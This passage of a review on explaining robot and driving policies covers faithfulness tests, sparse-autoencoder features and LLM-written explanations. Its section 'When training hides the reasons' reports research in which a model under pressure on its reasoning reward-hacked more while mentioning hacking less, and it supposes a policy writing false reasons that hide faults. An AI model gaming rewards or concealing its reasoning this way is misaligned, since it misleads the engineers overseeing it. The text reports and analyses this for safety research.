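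| What the training rewarded | Trajectory error | Responses with all five pairs consistent |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 6.12 | 27.7% |
| Accurate trajectories | 4.17 | 43.4% |
| Reasoning that predicts the final answer | 5.55 | 25.0% |
| Reasoning tested by counterfactual swaps | 4.20 | 43.9% |
| Reasoning that agrees with an expert's | 4.28 | 57.5% |
| Accurate trajectories and Pinocchio's approval | 4.32 | 61.4% |

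Foutter and colleagues report gains in faithfulness of 4% and 18%, but these figures are percentage-point differences in consistency. The policy trained with Pinocchio scored 4 points higher than the one rewarded for agreeing with an expert's reasoning. It scored 18 points higher than the one rewarded only for accurate trajectories, but its trajectory error was also about 4% higher.

Gemini also judged the final results, so part of the Pinocchio policy's lead over the other policies may come from learning what Gemini accepts. The policy rewarded for agreeing with an expert was better at describing the scene and drawing a justification from it. Pinocchio's policy made up for this because its trajectories fitted its reasons more often.

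Measuring consistency also doesn't show how much a policy's words influence its driving. Training with counterfactual swaps most resembled overwriting the reasoning, but the resulting policy's text was barely more consistent than that of the policy rewarded only for trajectories. Its words might still have influenced its driving more. An overwriting test on all the finished policies could have shown this, but the comparison didn't include one.

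### Edited pictures of hazards

To test how the policies handled rare events, Foutter and colleagues had Gemini add hazards to 66 driving scenes. These included a fire on the road, an oncoming vehicle in the car's lane and a falling cyclist. A good response had to mention the hazard and plan a suitable trajectory because of it. Gemini again judged the responses.

| Policy | Reasoning responds | Trajectory responds | Both, with the right connection |
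|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with Pinocchio | 18.2% | 31.8% | 7.6% |
| Rewarded for agreeing with an expert's reasoning | 9.1% | 21.2% | 4.5% |
| Rewarded for accurate trajectories | 16.7% | 24.2% | 4.5% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 16.9% | 15.4% | 4.6% |

In one edited scene with a cyclist, the policy rewarded for accurate trajectories produced text about slowing down but planned to speed up. Alpamayo's text was about yielding, but its trajectory steered to the side without braking. The policy trained with Pinocchio gave the cyclist as its reason and braked.

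The reported 1.6-fold improvement over Alpamayo in responding to rare counterfactual scenes comes from the last column. With 66 scenes, however, 7.6% is five correct responses, against about three for each of the other policies, and two extra successes are very weak evidence of a real difference. More noticeably, every policy failed to connect its reasoning and driving properly in more than nine out of ten scenes.

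These edits have the same weakness as removing the tree. They changed the road and not the text, so the hazard could have affected the words and the trajectory separately. The experiment also compared planned trajectories without letting the car drive on, so it did not test how the car's errors would affect its later driving.

### When training hides the reasons

Rewarding or penalising the text itself can make it less informative. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, 2026) describes an example that Google found in a small training run, separate from Google's production models, which put direct pressure on what a language model wrote in its reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results, which concern reward hacks, solutions that earn a high score by a shortcut instead of doing the task properly.

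During training, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in its reasoning. The share of reward hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the pressure on the reasoning, the frequency of hacking-related words stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure caused the drop.

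Pinocchio's reward favours agreement between words and actions instead of penalising words about shortcuts. A policy can reach that agreement by changing either its driving or its words. Suppose a car stops because its network wrongly detects a vehicle on an empty road, and it writes that a vehicle is in the way. The critic would give the text a lower score because it doesn't match the scene. Training might then remove the false detection, or it might leave the detection in place and teach the policy to write about a nearby junction instead. The second result would raise the consistency score but hide the fault from engineers.

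### Reasoning without words

In *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*, Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026) argue that words are too coarse to guide a robot from moment to moment. A step such as "first complete subtask 1" may cover many short sequences of movement, and gives little information about which way the arm should go now. They replaced the text with "continuous thoughts", lists of numbers that the policy produces before it plans its movements. During training, a second copy of the network, updated slowly to follow the first, also had to use these numbers to predict the right actions.

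Wu and colleagues tested the policy on simulated household tasks with changes such as moved objects or different goals. It succeeded 64.0% of the time on average, compared with 58.0% for π0.5, a widely used VLA. When objects were in new positions, it succeeded 39.3% of the time, compared with 26.8% for π0.5. They also report that, on two real robots, average success on parts of tasks was 40.4% and 26.3% higher than with π0.5.

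This is good evidence for functional reasoning, but nobody can read the thoughts as sentences. If numbers turn out to guide robots better than text, developers may have to choose between effective and readable reasoning. Another way to get an explanation would be to look for readable information inside the network, whether or not it writes anything.

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what the internal parts of a trained network represent and do. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, used this approach to study how instructions affect two VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. They changed the wording of an instruction, then copied internal activity from a run with the original instruction into one layer of a run with the changed one. If this moved the output back towards the original action, that layer carried information that affected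 the action.

Both policies reacted strongly to an empty instruction and to reversed directions, such as "right" instead of "left". They reacted much less to rephrasing, which is usually desirable, and to the names of objects that weren't in the scene, which is more worrying. A robot that reaches for the cup when asked for a trumpet may be relying more on what it sees than on the instruction. The experiment measured how much the words influenced the action, not whether the network interpreted them correctly.

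### Splitting a network's activity into features

Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) developed MIND, a method that names parts of a VLA's internal activity and uses them to explain failures, in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*. Each layer of a VLA represents every image patch, instruction word and part of the coming action as a long list of numbers, called an activation. The individual numbers are hard to interpret because each may mix several kinds of information, and a single fact, such as the gripper's position, may be spread over many of them.

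A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation from a small number of features. Each feature i has a direction uᵢ and a strength αᵢ, which is zero when the feature is off. The rebuilt activation is

x̂ = b + Σ αᵢuᵢ,

where b is a fixed starting point. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ αᵢ.

The first term penalises errors in rebuilding the activation, and the second penalises using many features or strong ones.

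For example, suppose b is zero and the activation is (3, 4). The autoencoder could rebuild it from the feature (1, 0) at strength 3 and the feature (0, 1) at strength 4, for a total strength of 7. If it has also learned the feature (0.6, 0.8), it can use that one alone at strength 5. The penalty favours the second solution because its total strength is lower, so the autoencoder represents the activation with a single feature, which might mean "the gripper is about to close".

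Each activation in OpenVLA, another widely used VLA, has 4,096 numbers. MIND's autoencoder for OpenVLA has 16,384 features, of which about 40 to 50 are on at a time. The autoencoder receives no information about what the features mean, so they still have to be named.

### Naming a feature and clamping it

Ahmed and colleagues fixed a list of possible names before looking at any feature. Some names describe a state, such as "bowl grasped", and others describe the next action, such as "gripper closing next". A feature gets a name only if the description is true in at least 90% of the cases where the feature fires. The feature must also fire in at least 5% of the cases where the description is true. Among the names that qualify, the program picks the one whose cases the feature covers best. The feature must then pass the same tests on recordings that were not used to choose the name.

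Even a valid name shows only that the feature and the event it names occur together. To test whether the policy acts through a feature, the researchers clamp it, holding it at a fixed high value while the robot moves. If clamping the feature for "arm going down next" sends the arm down, the feature can influence the movement.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025) had already reported steering OpenVLA and π0, the predecessor of π0.5, by changing internal directions related to speed and direction of movement. Ahmed and colleagues clamped single features in OpenVLA on a simulated task that had not been used to fit or name them. For twelve of the fourteen motion concepts tested, the share of steps in which the arm moved the named way rose from 0–25% to 92–100%. Clamping other features to a similar level, or pushing the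 activation in a random direction, raised the share by at most 8 percentage points for these concepts. For the other two, both downward movements, clamping raised the share from about 35% to 68% and 54%.

In π0.5, the clamp had the opposite effect. Clamping a feature named for movement in one direction reduced the share of steps in that direction from 0.36 to 0.06. Clamping another feature raised the share to 1.00, although the researchers' closest label for that feature was movement the other way, which fitted at most 37% of its firings. The first feature's name correctly predicted the robot's next move when nobody interfered, but anyone who strengthened the feature to get more of that movement would have steered the arm the wrong way.

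### A gripper that closes too early

Suppose a robot closes its gripper just short of a bowl. Someone watching can't tell whether the policy misjudged the bowl's position or had the position right but closed too soon. If the feature "gripper closing next" is on while "gripper near bowl" is still off, MIND reports an early decision to close rather than an error in the bowl's position.

In one recorded failure, the alarm sounded 32 steps after the attempt began to go wrong. The decision to close the gripper contributed 30% of the evidence for the alarm, and no feature for a grasped bowl ever activated. Another 32% came from the inactivity of features that are active in every ordinary frame, which is harder to express as a reason.

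MIND calculates these contributions by comparing the failing attempt with successful ones. It records whether each named feature is on, how much of the recent past it has been on, and how often it has switched. A simple linear model turns these numbers zⱼ into a score s that rises when failure looks likely. The difference from the average successful frame is then

s − s̄ = Σ wⱼ(zⱼ − z̄ⱼ),

where the bars mark averages over successful frames and wⱼ is the weight of each number. The explanation is therefore contrastive, with an ordinary successful attempt as the foil. But the fact it explains is the alarm. The sum shows exactly why the alarm sounded here rather than in a normal run, and a person still has to infer why the gripper closed.

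That inference has two gaps. First, a feature can be validly named for a concept even if it is inactive in up to 95% of the cases where the concept applies, so its inactivity doesn't prove that the policy lacked the information. Second, the policy may hold information about a concept that has no validly named feature. In a cup-stacking task on a real robot, only six concepts still had validly named features at the main position the researchers examined, but a simple classifier could read every concept on the list from the policy's activations. A low value for "close to cyclist" on CW-Net's display was similarly ambiguous.

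The other gap is that the clamping test's fourteen concepts did not include closing the gripper. Even for those fourteen, the test held a feature at one and a half times the highest value it had reached during the autoencoder's training. This shows that the feature can move the arm, but not that it caused a particular movement at its normal strength. A better test for the bowl would be to repeat the attempt with "gripper closing next" held at zero until the gripper reaches the bowl. If the gripper still closed early, something other than that feature would be responsible.

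### Detecting failures and identifying their type

Ahmed and colleagues compared MIND's alarm with one that used the whole activation instead of named features. They measured each alarm's AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen failed attempt higher than a randomly chosen successful one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. They tested the alarms on π0.5 in simulation, moving objects around to make more attempts fail. The AUROC was 0.991 for the named features and 0.988 for the whole activation. With 77 failures and 88 successes, this difference is too small to show that either alarm is better.

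The main result is that restricting the alarm to named features did not make it worse. The restricted alarm caught 99% of the failures, compared with 95%, and gave false alarms in 3% of successful attempts instead of 6%. It went off a median of 10 steps after an attempt started to go wrong, compared with 25.

On a real robot arm running π0.5, neither alarm was clearly better than chance. The AUROC of the named features was 0.70 for putting a pot and its lid on a stove and 0.60 for stacking cups. An operator stopped the failing attempts after about two seconds, so the recordings contained little of each failure.

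Identifying the type of failure was harder still. A language model turned MIND's record into a short note that categorized the failure correctly in only 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures in simulation. A mechanical rule applied to the same record did about as well. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that clearer wording would not have solved the problem, because the list of concepts didn't cover the stages that distinguish the types of failure.

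### Are most features memorised?

Eight months earlier, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) had reached a less encouraging conclusion in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*. They found that most features in π0.5 and OpenVLA were tied to particular training recordings or scenes. Such features can be easy to understand, and 79% of the 120 features they inspected by hand matched a recognisable event or scene. But a feature that identifies an office with a chessboard explains little about what the robot will do in a kitchen.

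To sort thousands of features, the researchers labelled 30 by hand as general or memorised and fitted a simple classifier to four measurements, such as the share of recordings in which a feature was active. General features tended to be active briefly in many recordings, for example whenever the robot grasped something, while memorised ones tended to stay active throughout a few similar recordings.

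| Policy and training data | Features classed as memorised |
|---|---|
| π0.5, trained further on LIBERO (130 simulated tasks) | 97.4% |
| π0.5, trained further on DROID (1,545 real tasks) | 89.2% |
| OpenVLA, trained further on one part of LIBERO | 99.6% |

The exact percentages depend on a classifier that Swann and colleagues trained only on features they were sure about. They recommend comparing the figures with one another, and the comparison suggests that more varied training data produces more general features. They also cite tests in which VLAs' success rates fell from above 90% to nearly zero when experimenters systematically changed the task, which fits the idea that the policies had memorised much of their behaviour.

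Some of the general features had clear effects on the robot. One was normally active when the gripper was above an object, just before a grasp. When Swann and colleagues strengthened it, the arm went to the object and hovered there without picking it up. Strengthening another, related to carrying things, made the arm skip the grasp and go straight to the destination. In one run, the arm pushed a basket out of the way.

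Ahmed and colleagues argue that the high share of memorised features comes from Swann and colleagues' method. They say it averaged the activations of all the image patches, words and action parts in a frame before splitting them into features, whereas MIND handles each one separately. Wulff and Cangelosi cite earlier work that supports this objection, which found that such averaging destroys information the policy needs for its actions. Ahmed and colleagues also object that a person named the features after inspecting recordings, without testing the names on other recordings.

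The two sets of results are closer than this disagreement suggests. In OpenVLA, at most 59 of MIND's 16,384 features (less than 0.4%) kept their names at new starting positions in any one group of tasks. Swann and colleagues classed 42 of 9,389 features in the same policy (about 0.45%) as general. The figures aren't directly comparable, because a feature that MIND leaves unnamed isn't necessarily memorised. It may represent something useful that isn't on the list. But MIND's success in steering OpenVLA required only a few dozen reliable features, so it doesn't show that most of the others are general.

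### Would single neurons do?

Sparse autoencoders would be less necessary if a network's neurons, its basic computing units, were already readable. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that they mostly are. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main function, if positive and negative values count separately. Anthropic researchers found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

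Ahmed and colleagues got quite different results for robot policies. When they applied their naming rule to OpenVLA's neurons, none received a name that held up on new recordings. In π0.5, neurons covered almost as many concepts per task as features did (6 to 8, compared with 7 to 10), but nearly all of the neurons' concepts applied to every part of the planned movement at once. For decisions about one particular step of the movement, neurons covered one concept and features covered six.

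These findings don't contradict the claims about language models. Under MIND's rule, a neuron passes only if it matches something on a fixed list, such as "bowl lifted", so a neuron with one clear job that nobody had listed would fail. Training on robot recordings may also change what neurons do. In LingBot-VLA, a third policy, even the individual numbers in an activation were often readable when they concerned movement. In a task where two arms lift a pot, these numbers covered up to 25 concepts about the next action, close to the features' 28 or 29. They covered only 4 concepts about the state of the robot and the pot, compared with the features' 9 or 10. An engineer could almost have done without the autoencoder to find out which way the arms would move next, but would have needed it to check whether the policy had lost track of the pot.

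## Language models that phrase explanations from a robot's records

A robot policy that writes its own reasons has to supply both the facts and the wording. Some researchers instead have the robot's programs keep a symbolic record of what it did and why, and use a language model (a neural network that produces text) to put the record into words. For the hospital robot, a language model could write, "I used the lifts because the corridor would have taken ten seconds longer." It could also add an equally natural-sounding reason that isn't in the record, such as that the robot didn't want to disturb the patients.

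### Two plans for fetching a drink

An ontology is a formal vocabulary that defines the kinds of things in some area and the relations between them. *Ontological Foundations for Contrastive Explanatory Narration of Robot Plans* (Olivares-Alarcos, Foix and colleagues, 2025) introduces an ontology for comparing plans. In its example, someone asks a robot for a drink without saying which one, so the robot has to choose between two plans.

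| Plan | Tasks | Cost | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring tea from the microwave | 6 | 27 | 27 s |
| Bring cola from the fridge | 8 | 59 | 59 s |

The robot stores these figures as three-part facts, each with a subject, a relation and an object:

```
bringing tea  | has cost  | tea cost
tea cost      | has value | 27
```

Rules then compare the numbers and add new facts, such as that bringing tea is cheaper than bringing cola. One plan counts as better only if it wins on every quality:

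better(A, B) if q(A) < q(B) for q = cost, duration and number of tasks.

If each plan is better on at least one quality, the rules don't determine which plan is better overall. As written, they also don't determine this if one plan is better on two qualities and ties on the third. The researchers offer these rules as an example that users can replace, for instance with rules that give more weight to cost.

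The verdict is easy to check, but it covers very little. Cost and duration have the same values here, so "cheaper" and "faster" give the same reason. The person may also just want a cola. For such cases, Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues suggest that the robot could present the comparison and ask the person to choose.

Their program, ACXON, turns the facts into text. It collects what the robot knows about both plans and removes whatever they share, such as a common task. Winikoff's filter similarly removed the goals that two actions had in common. ACXON then groups the remaining facts into sentences. The user can choose from three levels of detail. The first gives only direct comparisons between the plans, the second adds each plan's tasks and qualities, and the third adds further facts about those, such as the actual cost.

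A test on 30 pairs of plans from planning competitions compared ACXON with an older program that described each plan separately. At the most detailed level, ACXON used an average of 91 facts, compared with 306 for the older program, but its text would still take more than four minutes to read aloud. The shortest version would take about nine seconds. The wording is awkward, as in "'bringing tea' is better plan than and is cheaper plan than 'bringing cola'".

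### Shortening the comparison

In *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models*, Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues (2026) instructed a language model to shorten ACXON's text and simplify its language while keeping the meaning.

The researchers recorded 18 runs in which a robot arm and one person inspected a tray of 12 computer drive cases together. When the robot wasn't confident about a case, it left the case for the person to check. The "cost" of a run was the number of times this happened. They varied the robot's confidence threshold and the order of the person's actions to make the runs differ.

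They also added a new kind of fact, whether a run was typical. For each quality, a program finds the narrowest range that contains at least 68% of the values, which here means 13 of the 18. A run is typical if all three of its qualities fall within their ranges. For example, if five runs took 20, 27, 28, 29 and 40 minutes and the range had to contain three of them, it would be 27 to 29 minutes. The 20-minute run would be atypical even though it was the fastest, so "atypical" does not necessarily mean "bad".

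Comparing each run with every other run gave 153 pairs. The table shows the average results before and after the language model rewrote the text. Higher reading-ease scores mean easier text.

| Level of detail | Words | Reading ease | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 → 19 | 87 → 86 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 742 → 105 | 68 → 81 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 1,789 → 132 | 48 → 85 | 0.79 |

The researchers estimate that listening time for the most detailed version fell from about 12 minutes to 55 seconds. This is a large practical gain, since few people would listen to a robot for 12 minutes.

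The results don't show that the shorter texts are accurate. Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues treat similarity as a measure of whether the meaning survived, but they calculated it by counting words. If a and b are the word counts of the two texts, leaving out common words such as "the", the similarity is

a · b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

"Plan X is cheaper than Plan Y" and "Plan Y is cheaper than Plan X" contradict each other, but they get a perfect score of 1 because they contain the same words. A better test would turn each sentence of the new text back into facts and check them against the record. That would catch false statements, but someone would still have to judge whether the facts the text left out mattered.

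In the follow-up test, the researchers tried only one request, asking the system for a shorter explanation. This cut the most detailed texts from an average of 121 words to 61, but shortening can also remove important facts. In their example, the first answer describes Plan X as typical and Plan Y as atypical. The shorter answer still calls Plan X typical but omits that Plan Y was atypical, which may be what a supervisor most needs to know. The researchers suggest that users could also ask for details that a summary left out, but they did not test this.

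One answer had the opposite problem. It listed almost every difference between two runs in 941 words and was harder to read than the original. The researchers found it by reading the output, and they recommend that anyone using the method do the same. They did not test the explanations on users and acknowledge that a user study would give a fuller picture of how well the system adapts to requests.

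The comparisons also don't explain a decision. The two "plans" are completed runs, and the robot never chose between them. A supervisor can learn that one run took longer and included three doubtful cases, but not why the robot was unsure about them.

### Raw observations or a decision path

Many robots have no symbolic record of their reasons. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, tried to make one from a robot's behaviour. They recorded what an agent observed and did, then trained a decision tree to imitate the agent. To explain an action, the program follows the tree from top to bottom and lists the checks along the way, such as whether a certain room contains rubble. A language model then writes the explanation from this decision path.

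The method was tested on a simulated rescue in a building with 20 rooms, where an engineer clears rubble and a medic saves victims. Some agents explored every room first, some cleared rubble and rescued victims as soon as they found them, and others followed a fixed route and ignored the rubble and victims. In many situations, an exploring agent and a rescuing agent would make the same next move, so the move alone didn't reveal the strategy.

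The researchers compared explanations that the language model wrote from decision paths, from samples of the agent's past observations and actions, and from only the current observation and action. A human expert graded GPT-4's explanations, and the table shows how often the explanations identified the agent's strategy. The first two columns cover only the ambiguous situations.

| What GPT-4 received | Exploring first | Rescuing first | Fixed route |
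|---|---|---|---|
| Decision path | 90% | 90% | 80% |
| Past observations and actions | 0% | 60% | 5% |
| Current observation and action only | 0% | 70% | 0% |

Without the path, GPT-4 tended to assume that an agent in a rescue task was trying to rescue people. This assumption was often correct for agents that put rescue first and almost always wrong for the others. A newer model might infer more from the same recordings, but the error is natural because rescuing someone is the most plausible explanation for a rescue robot's behavior.

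Decision paths also led to far fewer hallucinations, meaning false statements presented as facts, in every category examined. Giving GPT-4 past observations and actions sometimes led to more hallucinations than giving it only the current situation, so more data about a robot doesn't necessarily make a language model's account of it more accurate. Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's answers were more cautious when it had less information.

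The 29 participants in one study were poor at noticing the errors, and the statements they marked as false had no significant relationship to the ones that were false. They also showed no significant preference for explanations based on decision paths over those based on past observations. Some realised that an explanation didn't fit the agent's strategy but accepted it anyway, because it could have been true of a different agent.

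Participants predicted the agent's next move significantly more accurately with the explanations based on paths than with no explanation, with explanations based on past observations, or with the path written out by a template. The template version contained the same checks, so this is good evidence that the language model's wording helped.

Some of what it added was interpretation. In one example the researchers gave the language model to imitate, an engineer moves east, and the path contains 32 checks, most of them about things that are absent. Two of the checks found rubble, in different rooms to the east. A human expert explained that the engineer appears to be looking for rubble and may be heading for the nearer pile. This is a reasonable guess, and the expert worded it as one, but the path doesn't include the engineer's purpose or destination.

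The path is also a post-hoc approximation of the agent. The trees chose the same action as the agent 83% to 100% of the time in the rescue task, 78% in Pac-Man and 75% in a task of finding a ball. The system gives no explanation when the tree and the agent disagree, which prevents some obvious errors. But these may well be the moments when the agent acts unusually and people most want an explanation. Even when the two agree, the tree may have reached the action for different reasons. Zhang and colleagues accept that the path isn't guaranteed to match the agent's real decision process, but argue that a rough account can still be useful if it captures the agent's general behaviour.

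The path covered the reasons for an agent's current move but usually contained little about what the agent would do afterwards. When a rescuing agent was about to reach its goal, GPT-4 correctly predicted its next action in only 40% of cases when given the path, compared with 75% when given past observations.

### One explainer for each part of the robot

A robot usually has separate software modules for planning, navigation, speech and other jobs, and these may need different kinds of explanation. *HEXAR* (Love, Gebellí and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sends each question to a specialised explainer, and tests it on a wheeled household robot with five modules.

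| Module | How its explainer works |
|---|---|
| Task planning | a language model reads the request, the plan and the status of each step |
| Navigation | a language model reads the filtered navigation log |
| Asking people for help | a causal model finds a change that would have led to success |
| Speech | a fixed sentence reports that the robot ran out of time |
| Recommending pizza | LIME finds the ingredient that mattered most |

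When someone asks a question, a selector checks the robot's latest plan. If a step failed or the plan was invalid, the selector calls the explainer for the module responsible. Otherwise, a language model picks the explainer that best fits the question.

The researchers created 20 situations with a known cause, such as a blocked route or a plan with a missing step. They ran each situation with three versions of the instruction and asked three questions about each run, which gave 180 answers. They compared HEXAR with a single language model that received all the same logs and with a version that ran all five explainers and had a language model merge the results.

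| Method | Named the true cause | Included something false | Accurate overall | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEXAR | 97% | 7% | 93% | 1.7 s |
| One language model with all the logs | 73% | 28% | 66% | 7.9 s |
| All five explainers, merged | 92% | 32% | 67% | 10.1 s |

The merged version's explanations almost always included the true cause, but they often added a false one. In one run, the robot couldn't fetch a coffee because it was plugged into its charger, which disabled navigation. Both HEXAR and the merged version reported this correctly, but the merged version added that the plan had been wrong because the robot hadn't gone to the kitchen first. Each explainer was asked to explain a problem, and the planning explainer tended to report one even when the plan was fine.

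Three of the researchers graded the answers without knowing which method had produced them, and they rarely disagreed. Their grades are better evidence that the answers were true than a similarity score, because they compared each answer with a known cause. They did not test whether the answers helped users. The single language model did about as well as HEXAR on several modules. Its clearest weakness was explaining requests for help, where HEXAR had a causal model.

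HEXAR chose the right explainer for 179 of the 180 questions. In the one failure, the planner had left out a trip to the living room, and someone asked, "Why didn't you go to the living room?" The selector called the navigation explainer, which answered that it didn't have enough information. The planning explainer could have identified the missing step.

The selector would probably do worse when the causes are more complicated. It calls only one explainer, so it can't combine causes from different modules. It also gives priority to a failed step, whatever the question. If the robot recommended a pizza and then ran out of time while speaking, a person who asked why it had chosen that pizza would hear about the speech failure, which would be true but wouldn't explain the choice.

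### Finding the relevant records

*Neurosymbolic Explanation Selection in Robotics* describes a system in which a language model selects the steps of the robot's plan that are relevant to a question, rather than selecting a module. The model then combines the navigation reports, heat maps and other records attached to those steps into one answer. On 180 questions about six plans, the system scored 0.91 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. A simpler method that compared the meanings of texts scored 0.62, and keyword matching scored 0.02.

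Searching the robot's records by keyword fails because people rarely use the robot's terms. For example, someone who asks why dinner was late may need the record of a blocked doorway. In a preliminary study, 30 users preferred the combined explanations to raw logs and to explanations from the planner alone. The F1 score measures only how well the system found the right steps and doesn't cover the accuracy of its final wording.

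Language models can also help people question a planner. Fouilhé and colleagues found that users rated their planning tool significantly better when a language model handled the explanations than when they used the basic interface. Users also seemed to reach an acceptable plan in fewer rounds, but this was only a trend.

A nurse won't learn about the locked door in the east corridor from a summary of the travel times, however clearly it is worded. The system would still need something like model reconciliation to convey that information.

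### Creating new records with a simulator

A record of what happened is often not enough to work out what would have happened under different conditions. In *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2026) therefore let a language model run experiments in a driving simulator before it answers. The model can add or remove a vehicle, make one act differently, or look up what a vehicle was doing at a certain time.

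In the main example, a user asks about a car that changed lanes. The language model reruns the simulation without a vehicle that had merged in front of the car, and the car stays in its lane. The model then puts the vehicle back and makes the car stay in its lane, which reduces safety and efficiency. Together, these results explain why the car changed lanes rather than staying where it was. They come from interventions in a simulator, so their accuracy depends on how well it imitates real drivers.

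The researchers tried the method with five language models in ten driving scenarios. Compared with other methods, it raised the perceived correctness of the explanations by at least 7.7% for all five models, and it raised the accuracy of predictions about a vehicle's goal by 23% for four of them. Another language model judged the explanations and made the predictions, so these results don't show how much the explanations would help people.

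The same example contains a conclusion that the experiments don't support. The language model looked up what a third vehicle was doing, found that it was giving way, and concluded that the vehicle had no influence on the lane change. But the car may have changed lanes partly because the third vehicle gave way. To find out, the language model would have had to remove that vehicle or make it behave differently.
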